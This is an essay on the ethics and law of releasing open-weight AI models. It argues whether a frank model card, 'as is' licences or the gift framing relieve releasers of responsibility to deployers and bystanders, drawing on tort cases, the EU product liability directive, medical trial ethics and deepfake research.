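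Under Voorhoeve's alternative, the officials should judge Walker's position by what happens to him, because he had no informed choice. Curious had one, so they should judge her position by the options she had and how likely she was to choose badly. An informed chance to avoid lung disease is better than simply getting it, so Inform Everyone beats Vivid Warning. But a strong temptation to do something disastrous makes a person's options worse, and Voorhoeve thinks Curious's position under Inform Everyone is worse than a week's cough. Low Emissions is therefore the best of the three policies.

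### Later replies

Stemplowska (2013), in *Harmful Choices*, thinks that neither philosopher has explained why choice matters. Her objection concerns the causal thesis, the idea that factors outside people's control cause everything they do. If it is true, Curious was always going to climb the fence. Stemplowska argues that each account must either assume that the thesis is false or fail to explain some of the choices between policies.

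Scanlon answered that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about risk, not about the value of choice. In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska* (2013), he changed his position and accepted that people should sometimes judge a risk from the point of view they had before anyone knew who would be harmed. From that point of view, the standard warning makes every resident safer.

He compares it to giving everyone a vaccine that works for 95 percent of people, when nobody can tell in advance whom it will fail. Those who catch the disease still received some protection. Stemplowska disputes the comparison in a later paper, *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*. She points out that people often do know who will ignore a warning, such as a friend who always texts while driving. She adds that the warning was the reason Curious went, so it did more than fail to protect her. A closer comparison would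 be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but makes 5 percent of people suicidal.

Stemplowska would instead hold people responsible for harm to themselves when they take risks with no regard for the undue burdens others will bear. Her example is a person who visits the waste site expecting the public health service to pay for any treatment. Curious may therefore still have a complaint if she reasonably believed her visit would not impose such burdens.

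The point about warnings that attract people applies to open-weight models. A hobbyist might read on a model card that users can remove the safeguards, remove them out of curiosity, follow the altered model's advice on mixing cleaning products and injure himself. The card helped to cause his injury, as the leaflet did for Curious. The haulage manager is different, because he would have used the model whether or not he had read the card. The warning only gave him a chance to avoid the loss, so the objection does little to help his firm.

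### The firm's lost contract

On all three accounts, the firm may have no complaint against the releaser, but the conditions differ. The will-based view requires the manager to have accepted the risk, not just read about it. If he clicked a box agreeing that the firm would bear any loss from untested uses, and meant it, the firm has no complaint. Without the box, a defender has to argue that he accepted the risk by switching the filter on. That is plausible if he thought, "If this goes wrong, it's our problem," but less so if he never considered who would bear the loss. Once the manager has validly consented, the releaser owes the firm no further protection against that risk.

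The forfeiture view does not require such agreement. On this view, the firm cannot complain, even though the releaser could have done more to protect it, because the manager knew of the danger and could have tried the filter on last year's applications first. Voorhoeve suggests one limit, that there must be a good reason why the harm comes with the option. Suppose the releaser knew that an error in a settings file made the rankings unreliable, but published a warning instead of spending an afternoon fixing the file. The firm could still reasonably ask why the error was there.

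On the value-of-choice view, whether the warning was enough depends on the circumstances. The firm stood to lose money, had a clear warning, and could easily have tested the filter or done without it. The releaser could not test a general-purpose model for every possible use. The warning was therefore probably enough. It might not be enough if the releaser later learned that many firms were building the same filter and losing good applicants. A releaser with a contact list like Apertus's could easily email those firms, and a firm that never received a message could fairly say that it deserved better protection.

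Voorhoeve's account could require still more, because it factors in how likely people are to choose badly. A manager with 400 applications to review will be tempted to skip a test that takes a week to design. A releaser that knows this could publish a ready-made test, with invented applications and the expected rankings, so that checking the filter takes an hour. The more a bad choice could harm the deployer, the stronger the case for providing the test.

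The accounts also disagree about the original haulage firm, whose staff never opened the card and so neither consented to the risk nor knowingly passed up a safer option. A defender of the forfeiture view could add that negligent people also lose their complaints, but then knowing choice would no longer explain why complaints are lost. Scanlon's view covers the firm more naturally. If the warning was easy to find, the staff had a fair chance to avoid the loss, just as he had a fair chance to collect his shoes from the gym. Scanlon's view therefore best supports the claim that people who download a model accept risks they never read about. But it does so only where the warning and the releaser's other precautions were together enough, so a releaser that relies on this view cannot also claim that it owes only disclosure.

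## Buyer beware, free gifts and "as is" terms

A defender of the disclosure argument can rely on a rule about who bears the loss instead of on consent. Under caveat emptor, or "let the buyer beware", whoever acquires a thing bears the risk of its defects. Informed consent depends on what a person understood and agreed to, so it cannot cover the haulage staff who never opened the model card. Caveat emptor covers them anyway, because their firm took the flawed model and so bears the loss.

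The English case Chandelor v Lopus (1603) shows how harsh the rule can be. A goldsmith sold a stone for £100 and told the buyer it was a bezoar, a lump from an animal's stomach that people believed could cure poisoning. The stone was not a bezoar, but the buyer lost his case because the goldsmith had only said it was one and had not guaranteed it.

Pure caveat emptor requires no disclosure. *Consumers and Their Protections*, a chapter on business ethics, cites television advertisements for prescription drugs, which can seem to spend half their time on warnings and complications. Under pure caveat emptor, drugmakers could cut most of these warnings because they would worry less about lawsuits. A releaser who publishes a frank model card therefore does far more than the rule requires.

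That result is a problem for the disclosure argument. If caveat emptor is enough, a releaser that hid everything it knew is as safe from complaint as a candid one, and the model card makes no difference. The argument's defender needs a narrower rule, that people who take a model bear only the risks the releaser told them about.

### Bargaining, inspection and price

Caveat emptor is easiest to defend in a market like a horse fair, where both parties know horses, the buyer can look at the animal's teeth, and a horse with a cough sells for less.

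Nobody negotiates the terms of an open-weight model, so the haulage firm cannot pay for a guarantee, though it can choose a different free model. But the releaser is not always the stronger party, since individuals contribute most of the models on Hugging Face. If an insurance company builds a product on a student's model, it seems fair for the company to bear the risk. An American appeals court took a similar view in a case about a kit for a home-built aircraft. It upheld the seller's disclaimer partly because the buyer knew about aeroplanes, had investigated the kit thoroughly and had changed the sales agreement.

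Open weights are easier to inspect than most goods. The firm could have tested the model on its own machines for months and deleted it at no cost. But a buyer can learn much less by looking at billions of numbers than by looking at a horse's teeth, and developers usually withhold the training data. Testing on last year's applications would probably reveal that the filter rejects good drivers, but it might not reveal a fault that appears only with a rare foreign licence, or one that somebody deliberately planted during training. Caveat emptor is therefore more reasonable for faults that users could find in their own trials than for hidden ones.

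The argument from price is weaker. In *Danger Is My Business*, Ausness (2014) gives personal autonomy and consumer choice as reasons to let people buy dangerous products, including ones that are cheaper because they are less safe. A releaser that skips safety tests cannot pass on the savings through a lower price, because the model is already free. It might release more models or release them sooner, which would benefit users, or it might keep the money.

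*Consumers and Their Protections* also describes a utilitarian defence, that caveat emptor makes society happier by making the economy more efficient. This defence works best when the people who choose a product also suffer from its defects, because they then have a reason to be careful. The haulage firm had less reason to be careful about Karim's job prospects than about its own contracts. The chapter's reply comes from the ethics of care, in which the relationships that hold a community together matter most. Developers who build on one another's models have such relationships, and would share less if they had to suspect every file.

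### What an "as is" clause achieves

Most open-weight models come with a modern version of caveat emptor. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences supply the work "as is", meaning with whatever faults it has, and disclaim liability for the consequences. Chae and colleagues found permissive licences, mostly these two, on 61.4 percent of the 500 most downloaded models. An "as is" clause is not a warning, because the same words accompany a recipe model and a model that can write malware, and a reader can learn nothing about either from them.

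The clause's moral effect depends on where a maker's duties come from. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez sets out three theories of those duties in his textbook *Business Ethics*.

On the contract view, a maker's duties come from its agreement with the buyer. The maker must keep its promises, disclose what the product is, and avoid deceiving or pressuring anyone. A disclaimer can greatly limit the maker's duties, because buyers are free to accept a product without a guarantee. But a disclaimer in the licence cannot excuse deception, such as a model card that falsely calls the model reliable for hiring.

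The contract view also applies only if there is a contract. Chae and colleagues explain that open-source licences are one-sided grants of permission, which take effect without anyone accepting them. They add that copyright may not cover model weights, so it is unclear how much permission users need. Someone who downloads a model under Apache 2.0 has had a chance to read the disclaimer but has not necessarily agreed to it.

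The due-care view holds that buyers cannot fully protect themselves because makers know far more about their products. Makers must therefore take reasonable care over design, production and information, even if the buyer has accepted a disclaimer. For a releaser, this means taking care in choosing the training data, checking the published files and writing the model card, among other things. A warning fulfils part of this duty, but an "as is" clause does nothing to fulfil it. Critics object that nobody can say exactly how much care is enough, and that makers may end up deciding which risks other adults can take.

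On the social-costs view, the maker should pay for injuries that its product's defects cause, even if it took every reasonable precaution and warned of every danger it could foresee. A disclaimer does not remove that obligation. When makers pay, they spread the cost of injuries across all their customers, and prices reflect the full cost of their products. Manufacturers complain that this liability costs too much. Santa Clara University's *Who Should Pay* cites a study that counted 1,500 product liability suits in American federal courts in 1974 and 13,500 in 1986, and it also reports steep rises in insurance premiums. The figures do not show how many of those suits were justified.

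The social-costs view is hard to apply to free models. A large company can cover the cost of injuries from its other business, but a volunteer has no customers to share it. The view is also mainly about who should pay, which is a separate question from who did wrong, as with the sea captain's employer. The due-care view suits open-weight models better because it doesn't require a contract or a price, and what counts as reasonable care can vary with the danger and the releaser's means. It has also become more familiar to business. Federwisch reports in *The Ethics of Product Usage* that Velasquez told a 2006 meeting that the notion of corporate moral responsibility had expanded significantly in recent decades.

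### The gift argument

Velasquez's theories are about manufacturers that sell things, but releasers give their weights away. People who download a model had no prior claim to it, and if they dislike its risks, they can leave it alone and be no worse off. A seller can spend part of the price on safety, but a giver has to pay for every test itself and may keep the model private if its duties are heavier. On this argument, a giver should disclose the dangers it knows of, and the recipient should be grateful for anything beyond that.

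American courts have applied almost exactly this rule to neighbours. In *Howell v. Amerson* (Georgia Court of Appeals, 1967), a man asked to borrow an electric drill that had shocked three people without injuring them. The owner, who had fitted a new plug, warned him, "It will shock you." He then tried the drill on a steel surface, felt nothing and handed it over, saying, "It didn't shock me; it's O.K." The borrower may have died from a shock soon afterwards. The court ruled that the owner had fulfilled his duty by warning of the only defect he knew about. It added that an unpaid lender is not liable for failing to mention a danger he did not know of, even if he should have known.

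This is the closest legal precursor to the disclosure argument, but it has two weaknesses as a moral guide. It excuses a lender who carelessly fails to find out about a danger, which may be tolerable for a drill that one neighbour borrows but is much less so for a model that millions of people download. The owner also followed his warning with a reassurance, as a company does if it admits in its model card that the safeguards can fail but calls the model safe in its launch announcement.

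The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, states the duty more generally. Section 388 applies to someone who supplies a thing for another person to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm from the intended use if he:

- knows, or has reason to know, that the thing is likely to be dangerous for that use
- has no reason to believe that the users will realise this
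- fails to take reasonable care to inform them.

Section 405 extends this liability to lenders, as the Supreme Court of New Mexico's *Villanueva v. Nowlin* (1966) explains. In that case, a welding machine's exposed fan blades injured a worker's hand. The court decided that the lender did not have to warn him, because anyone who glanced at the machine could see the danger. By the same reasoning, a releaser might not have to tell AI engineers that fine-tuning can remove safeguards, since they already know.

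Section 388 supports the gift argument less than it first appears to. Under its "reason to know" test, a releaser with clear evidence of a danger could not avoid the duty to warn by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. The section also applies to people who charge for what they supply. *Erickson v. Prudential Property & Casualty Insurance*, a Wisconsin case, quotes an official comment that defines suppliers to include sellers and lessors as well as donors and lenders. A warning of hidden dangers is therefore the minimum that every supplier owes, and sellers owe more under other rules. Anyone making the gift argument must still show that a releaser should be treated as a donor or lender rather than a seller.

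### Is a company a giver?

The lender in *Davis v. Sanderman*, a 1938 Iowa case, gained only the satisfaction of helping a neighbour. Few companies that publish models are in that position. Tang and colleagues note that open AI development can serve a company's strategic interests, and they cite research on how developers come to depend on the few companies that supply the underlying models. A free model can also attract customers for paid hosting or weaken a rival that charges for access.

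Section 392 of the Restatement sets a higher standard for people who supply something for use in their own business. They must take reasonable care to make it safe, or to discover its dangers and tell the users. In *Lilja v. Humphreys* (2011), a woman cut four fingers on a table saw with no blade guard while helping a friend remodel a house, part of which was going to become a beauty salon. The Appellate Court of Illinois decided that section 392 did not apply, because the friend had let her use the saw as a favour and had never agreed to provide tools. It also decided that the friend did not have to warn her of such an obvious danger.

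The ruling helps the releaser. The friend hoped to run a business in the house, but the court gave more weight to whether she had agreed to supply the saw for the work. The haulage firm runs its filter for its own purposes, and the releaser has not agreed to do anything for the firm. On a strict reading, the releaser has done the firm a favour, even if the releaser expects to profit indirectly.

Morally, this reading is too generous. We expect more of a business because someone who hopes to gain from supplying a thing can spend part of that gain on making it safe, whether the gain comes from the recipient or from someone else. A supermarket that hands out free cheese must make it as safe as the cheese it sells, because the samples are part of its business.

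Commercial interest is a matter of degree. A student who uploads a model for fun is giving a gift in the ordinary sense. A company that tells investors a release will strengthen its business can hardly tell the haulage firm that the model was a gift. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus are closer to the student than OpenAI or Alibaba is, but they have far more money and expertise than the student, which is another reason to expect more care from them even if they make no profit.

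### Warnings and safer designs

American law was once more generous to sellers who warned of a product's risks. An official comment on section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts let a seller assume that people would read and follow a warning. A product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective. But under section 2(b) of a later Restatement, on product liability, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe, as quoted in an NYU Law course outline.

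*Remove Child Before Washing* contrasts the older comment with comment l to the new section. According to comment l, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product should do so rather than leave a significant part of it to a warning. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design".

FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man saw a prominent warning against fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, illustrated with an exploding tyre throwing someone into the air. He fitted the tyre anyway, and the explosion left him with permanent brain damage. His lawyer argued that other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court ruled against the manufacturer despite the warning.

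The man had knowingly rejected the safe option, so on the forfeiture view he would have no complaint. The better explanation of the ruling is close to Voorhoeve's defence of Low Emissions. People predictably make mistakes with tyres, and the manufacturer could have made those mistakes much less harmful at a reasonable cost. The releaser with the faulty settings file was in the same position.

### The European directive

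The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Under the September 2024 text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Nor can it use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause would not help. The injured person's own fault may reduce the manufacturer's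 liability, but a third party's contribution to the damage does not. The preamble also describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern production fairly, which is close to the social-costs view. But the directive is milder than that view, because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

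The directive also contains a version of the gift argument. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, to avoid hampering research and innovation. Putting such software on an open repository does not normally count as placing it on the market. If a manufacturer then builds the software into a commercial product, the manufacturer can be liable for defects in the software, but the original developer is not.

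The exemption does not cover free products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble gives the example of products that a company supplies as part of a sponsoring campaign. The rules also apply to software supplied in exchange for personal data, if the supplier uses the data for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that publishes weights to promote its paid services would have difficulty arguing that the release is not part of a commercial activity. It is also unclear whether open-weight models are open-source software in the directive's sense, because the preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared, and most releasers withhold their training code.

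Many of the harms that open-weight models cause would not qualify for compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage and some damage to property or data. Discrimination and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so Karim would probably have no claim, and Ruth would need to show psychological damage. The haulage firm could not recover its lost contract, because the directive compensates only natural persons. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its agent's losses.

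These limits do not show that the excluded harms are morally less serious, since the directive leaves claims under other laws open. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers have split over whether to fill the gap by bringing back separate liability rules for AI.

### Whether a safer release is possible

A releaser can accept that warnings do not replace safer design but reply that open weights have no safer design. Under Comment l, adequate warnings are normally enough when a maker cannot reasonably implement an alternative. A determined user can remove any safeguard the releaser adds, so only keeping the model private would make it safer. On this view, a frank model card is the best protection an open-weight model can have.

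This is true of some safeguards and some users, but it does not follow that every design is equally unsafe. For example, filtering the training data is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse. Filtering sexual images out of the training data for Ruth's image model might not make it much less useful, because most users could do without them. The man could still have added them by further training, but that would have taken more skill and effort than switching off a refusal. For a model that helps medical researchers, however, filtering out virology might remove the main reason for publishing it.

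A safeguard can also be useful even if it wouldn't withstand an attack. Nobody at the haulage firm wanted to remove one. If the model had responded to requests to rank job applicants with a notice that its developer had never tested it for hiring, staff who never opened the model card would have seen the warning. Many copies of the model that had lost their documentation would also have kept the notice. The durability objection therefore does little to excuse a releaser from protecting people against carelessness.

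The releaser can also stage the release, offering the model online first, watching what goes wrong, and publishing the weights later. While the model is only online, the developer can still reverse a mistake, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. However, a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company has to wait for the weights, and a staged release will not reveal what attackers plan to do once they have them. Tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss are better suited to that.

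The moral question concerns everything the releaser could have done, including waiting or not publishing. American product law is narrower. It largely accepts the objection a defender may raise, that withholding a model is not a safer design for it, just as banning motorcycles is not a safer design for a motorcycle. The law usually requires a safer version of the same product, with a narrow exception for products so dangerous and of so little value that no reasonable person would supply them, such as toy guns that fire hard pellets at children.

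If the releaser has taken reasonable precautions and the remaining risk is modest, it may still owe the people who download the model only a clear warning. If the remaining risk is grave, the fact that no safeguard will last counts against releasing the weights. A company whose chemistry model could help amateurs make nerve agents cannot excuse publishing it by pointing out that anyone could remove its refusals.

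## People harmed who never saw the documentation

A climber who signs a waiver gives up her own right to complain about a fall. If she drops a metal clip on a child in the café below, the waiver does not affect the child's right to complain, because the child signed nothing. The last premise of the disclosure argument fails to account for this limit. According to that premise, nobody harmed has a complaint against the releaser once the people who took the model have accepted its risks.

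### Consent gives up only one's own claims

Suppose the man who made the sexual fake of Ruth had studied the model card and signed a statement accepting every risk in it. His signature would not affect Ruth's position, for the following reasons:

1. Ruth has a claim that the releaser not expose her to a serious risk without good reason.
2. Only Ruth, or someone with authority to act for her, can give up that claim.
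3. The man had no authority to act for her.
4. So his acceptance leaves her claim as it was.

The same reasoning applies to Karim and the haulage firm. Writers on medical ethics use the principle in different settings. *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research* discusses people who donate cells that scientists grow into small pieces of brain tissue. If that tissue ever became conscious, harming it would harm a third party, and the donor's right to decide about her own affairs would not cover that harm.

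Some people have authority to consent for others, as parents do for a small child. Karim may also have ticked a box on the application form agreeing to automated screening. That would permit the firm to screen him by computer, but hardly to use an untested filter, and it would not be an agreement with the releaser.

A promise to pay is different from consent. The first Apertus use policy required users to cover certain claims that third parties might bring against the Swiss institutions. Such a clause determines who ends up paying Ruth, but it does not reduce what anyone owes her.

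The other accounts of how a warning removes a complaint don't help the releaser either. Ruth did not knowingly pass up a safe option, and the model card gave her no more choice than the town's warnings gave Walker, who never heard them.

This argument shows that Ruth still has a claim, but not that the releaser violated it. If the releaser had a good enough reason to expose her to the risk, it met her claim even though she never agreed to be exposed.

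### The driver in the other car

American courts once had to decide whether a rule that protected buyers also protected people who had bought nothing. In March 1962 Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon. She noticed that it shook at high speed, but her husband thought the problem was too minor to take time off work for a repair. In April something metal, probably the drive shaft, dropped from the car and gouged the road. The Rambler swerved into the wrong lane and hit Anna May Waters's vehicle.

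In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court extended strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, to bystanders. The court said bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than buyers, because buyers can inspect a product and choose reputable makers and shops, while bystanders ordinarily can't.

The haulage firm was in a similar position to the Elmores, since it could have tested the model or picked another. Karim, like Waters, had no say in what came towards him. The analogy is weaker for Ruth, because the Rambler was defective, whereas the image model did what the man wanted once he had removed the safeguard. Strict liability is also a rule about who pays, not who acted wrongly. But the court's comparison doesn't depend on either point. People who cannot inspect or refuse a product have a stronger claim to protection than those who can,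 yet the disclosure argument would give them no protection.

### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face the same problem when a study endangers people who aren't in it. In 2016 two US government research institutes received a proposal to infect healthy volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers would have given informed consent, but they might have passed the virus to sexual partners, or to neighbours through mosquitoes. Infection during pregnancy can severely damage the baby's brain. Estimates of how often it caused abnormalities ranged from 6 percent in a US registry to 42 percent in a Brazilian study.

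In *Ethical Considerations for Zika Virus Human Challenge Trials* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2017), an independent panel that examined the proposal accepted that such a trial could be justified in principle but advised against one at the time. Doctors had found the virus in semen up to 93 days after infection, but most such studies confine volunteers for ten days at most. The panel considered enrolling only women, requiring long-acting contraception and isolating volunteers for longer. Several of these precautions relied on volunteers being honest about their sex lives and following instructions after they went home. The panel concluded that researchers must reduce the risks to third parties to near zero, because third parties generally cannot know about such risks, consent to them or protect themselves.

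In one respect a releaser has less control than those researchers, who could at least choose their volunteers and check on them.

Some ethicists, including panel member Holly Fernandez Lynch, find "near zero" too strict. At a 2021 workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), she pointed out that American rules sometimes let researchers enrol people without consent if the risk is no greater than the risks of daily life, according to OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk*. A near-zero limit would give bystanders more protection than those participants receive. She suggested either the daily-life standard or the broader legal standard of reasonable care. Later recommendations for COVID-19 infection trials, which she helped to write, required researchers to minimise third-party risks, keep them below an upper limit and justify them by the value of the study.

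Risk could be limited to near zero, to no more than that of daily life, or to what is reasonable given the benefits. These limits are very different, but none of them becomes looser because the participants have signed a consent form.

The Zika panel's members also worried about who would enforce any limit. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, they proposed a new review mechanism for trials that endanger bystanders. Seema Shah, who chaired the panel, said in UW Medicine's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* that ethics boards have to protect the people enrolled in a study, but for everyone else "no one is on the hook". A company that publishes weights usually doesn't have to satisfy an outside board that it has protected users or bystanders.

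A defender might reply that publishing weights is more like publishing research findings than like running a trial. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, another panel member, defines bystander risk as harm that results directly from research activities, and he excludes harm from the knowledge that research produces. But he was describing what ethics boards should review, and he wanted to keep that task narrow enough for them to manage. The philosopher Jonathan Herington told the same workshop that third parties can also suffer when people misuse a study's results. A model is also more than a set of findings. The man in Ruth's case did not have to learn how to paint a convincing nude, because the model made the picture for him.

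### Who could have used a warning

A warning protects someone only if they can act on it without unreasonable difficulty. If the firm had told Karim that an untested filter would read his application, he could have asked for a person to read it or telephoned the depot. A grandmother who learns that software can imitate her grandson's voice can agree on a password with him. Such people lose a chance to protect themselves when nobody warns them, so a releaser or deployer that can easily reach them has a reason to warn them. Even then, a warning may fail. A researcher on HIV cure trials told the OHRP workshop about two participants who infected their regular partners, although the research team had already counselled those partners.

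Ruth had no such chance. Publicising the model card more widely would not have helped her. Even if the releaser had sent her a personal letter explaining perfectly what its model could do, she could not have stopped a former colleague from using a photograph he already had. She could have deleted every picture of herself from the internet, but that would have been a great sacrifice and would not have removed his copy. A warning might have helped only if it named him, and the releaser had no idea who he was.

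*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual fakes on the anonymous message board 4chan, explains that an attacker needs only one photograph of the target, because current tools can animate it directly. Politicians cannot keep such a photograph private, because holding office requires an official portrait. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

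### Sexual deepfakes and open image models

The most detailed study of how people adapt open-weight image models for this purpose is *Deepfakes on Demand*, from the Oxford Internet Institute. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 downloadable models tagged "Celebrity" on the hosting site Civitai. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were small add-ons that let an existing open-weight model draw one particular person. Making one could take as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a good home computer.

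The tag was misleading, since one of the supposed celebrities had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 deepfake models built on the popular Stable Diffusion and Flux families and found that 96 percent depicted women. None of the model cards they examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted. Some uploaders used their descriptions to discourage people from making sexual images, but gave no sign of having done anything to prevent it.

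Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they cannot say how many downloads led to sexual fakes. Their figures are also out of date, because Civitai removed models of real people in May 2025. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a burst of posts sharing such tools on 4chan two months later, which suggests that some of the activity moved there. Three quarters of the requests for resources on 4chan were for tools people could run themselves. *From Celebrities to Anyone* attributes 61 percent of the celebrity videos in its sample, and 71 percent of the videos of other people, to one openly released model, Wan.

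These tools are available on Hugging Face as well as on obscure forums. In July 2026 the campaign group AI Forensics reported that seven of the site's nine most used image-editing tools produced a fake nude in response to a simple request, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. Moon (2026), in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, describes this as a majority of the site's models, but nine tools are a tiny fraction of what it hosts.

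Nobody has counted the people harmed by sexual deepfakes from open-weight models. Shultz's audit, for instance, covers deepfakes regardless of how they were made. Shultz notes that people often make them with downloaded tools, to which website takedown rules don't apply. Google searches still returned 47 results from one large deepfake site more than a month after the authorities seized it.

### How a model card helps people who never read it

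Ruth and Karim can benefit from a model card they never see if it changes what someone else does. Tamar Krishnamurti, who studies health decisions, gave the OHRP workshop an example from home tests for COVID-19. The official instructions gave almost the same advice after a negative result as after a positive one, and did not make clear that a negative result could be wrong. Her team wrote clearer instructions and tested them on volunteers in an online experiment. In high-risk scenarios, people who read the new version were more likely to say they would quarantine. The choices were hypothetical, but they show how information given to one person can protect another.

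In an invented example, a model released without a model card would cause 1,000 harms in a year, 700 from deliberate misuse and 300 from careless deployment. If each careless deployer would cause the same amount of harm and a third of them heed a model card, the card prevents 100 harms and 900 remain. Even if every careless deployer heeded it, the 700 harms from misuse would remain, because reading about a risk does not deter people who intend harm.

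The result depends heavily on what people use the model for. If 900 of the 1,000 harms came from carelessness, the same card would prevent 300 of them. A frank card is therefore much more useful for a language model that firms might use for hiring than for an image model whose main danger is fake sexual images.

A few pages of text that prevent a hundred harms do a lot of good. If the releaser had known that the model's rankings were unreliable and hidden this from the haulage firm, Karim could complain about the concealment as well as the rejection, even though the missing warning was meant for the firm. A releaser owes disclosure to third parties, but that may not be all it owes them, and the other 900 people can still ask why the company published the model.

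### Why third parties do not have a veto

A defender can accept everything so far and still deny that the releaser wronged anyone. Ruth did not consent, but pedestrians don't consent to the risk from passing cars either. If everyone at risk had to agree, nobody could drive, build a bridge or sell a kitchen knife.

Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, argues against requiring consent from everyone a medical study might affect. Almost any study imposes something on outsiders, if only heavier traffic, and a single refusal would stop it. Steel also shows that giving everyone a veto is sometimes impossible even in principle. Suppose driving to work slightly endangers a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that your floor will collapse on the neighbour below. You must do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour cannot both have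 a right to forbid the option that endangers them.

The same is true of open weights. Withholding a medical model might harm patients at a hospital that cannot send its records to an outside company, and those patients have not consented to that either. Getting everyone's consent is also difficult in practice, because nobody can list in advance everyone a project will affect. Attempts to bring informed consent into engineering and town planning have met the same problem. The releaser could not have listed Ruth, because it had no way of knowing she existed.

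A volunteer can refuse to join a trial, but a bystander cannot stop it. One explanation is that researchers use the volunteer's body to get their results. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that consent works differently for bystanders because researchers put them at risk without using them as a means. *Bystanders, risks, and consent* (2020) criticises proposals to set a very low limit on bystander risk regardless of how much good a trial might do. The man who used Ruth's photograph needed her permission. The releaser only made his act easier, so her complaint against the releaser has to be that it exposed her to this risk without a good enough reason.

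This is the best defence of releasing a model that may harm third parties. It replaces a request for permission with a justification, which the releaser has to be able to give to each person it puts at risk. Fernandez Lynch takes three considerations from the law of negligence that help to test one:

- what the activity achieves and what it damages
- whether a less risky alternative exists
- whether the people at risk can protect themselves.

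Because Ruth could not protect herself, the releaser needs a better reason for exposing her than for exposing the haulage firm.

Steel adds that communities have a right to set the rules for risky activities, and that democratic communities already exercise this right by making laws. A study that follows the law of a legitimate state therefore has the community's permission. A releaser could argue the same about a lawful release. That argument has some force where legislators have considered the question, but Steel is writing about medical research, which has detailed rules and officials to enforce them. People also download models in countries whose voters had no influence over the releaser's government. If the argument does succeed, it is because the release was lawful, so the model card matters only if the law requires one.

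### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Driving is easier to justify than many other risky activities because most people who face the risk of an accident also drive, take the bus or eat food that came by lorry. Each of us imposes a small risk on the others and gets something in return. Herington told the OHRP workshop that third-party risk is mainly a question of justice, including who bears the risk and who benefits.

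Sexual deepfakes do badly on this test. The risk falls overwhelmingly on women. Shultz found that women in parliament were 33 times as likely as men to be affected, after adjusting for age, prominence and other differences. The benefits of a free image model go to people who enjoy or profit from making pictures. Ruth may have benefited without knowing it, for example through a cheaper children's book, but far less than she lost.

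Herington also suggests that individuals might keep a veto over a few kinds of risk, such as those that threaten control of their bodies or their standing as equal citizens. A sexual fake takes control of how the victim's body appears to others, though it does not touch the body itself. If fakes drive women out of politics, they also damage equal citizenship. This is a reason to give the risk more weight than its probability alone would justify. It does not show that any woman may forbid any image model, since every such model carries some risk of this kind and Steel's objection would apply again.

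Karim's case is less one-sided. He bears the risk of a bad filter while the firm saves time, but job seekers also use language models to write applications and prepare for interviews. Whether the exchange is fair to him depends on how often such filters go wrong and whether they keep rejecting the same people.

### What openness is good for

Advocates of open release cite privacy, adaptation to local needs and outside research as benefits. Many also fear that without it, a few firms will control a technology that everyone depends on. Preventing this could also benefit Ruth and Karim, who have as much reason as anyone to fear concentrated power. For image models, Hawkins and colleagues mention uses in architecture, animation, education and advertising.

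Critics can accept all of this and still argue that a general case for openness does not justify every release. They say a developer could provide some of the benefits by giving selected researchers access to the weights, or by removing a dangerous ability before publishing. They also stress that a developer that is wrong about the benefits cannot take the model back. Advocates reply that selected access lets the developer choose its own critics, and would probably exclude users such as a hospital in a poor country.

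Both sides have a point, and they disagree more about openness in general than about any particular ability. Letting a clinic adapt a language model is a good reason to publish that model, but not to publish an image model that can undress people. A releaser who cites the image model's value to animators and architects still has to explain why they needed a version trained on sexual images.

### The risk that a release adds

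Advocates also argue that a releaser should be held responsible only for the risk its model adds beyond that of existing tools. OpenAI made this comparison when it decided to publish gpt-oss. If the man could have made an identical picture of Ruth with an older model, withholding the new one would not have prevented the harm to her.

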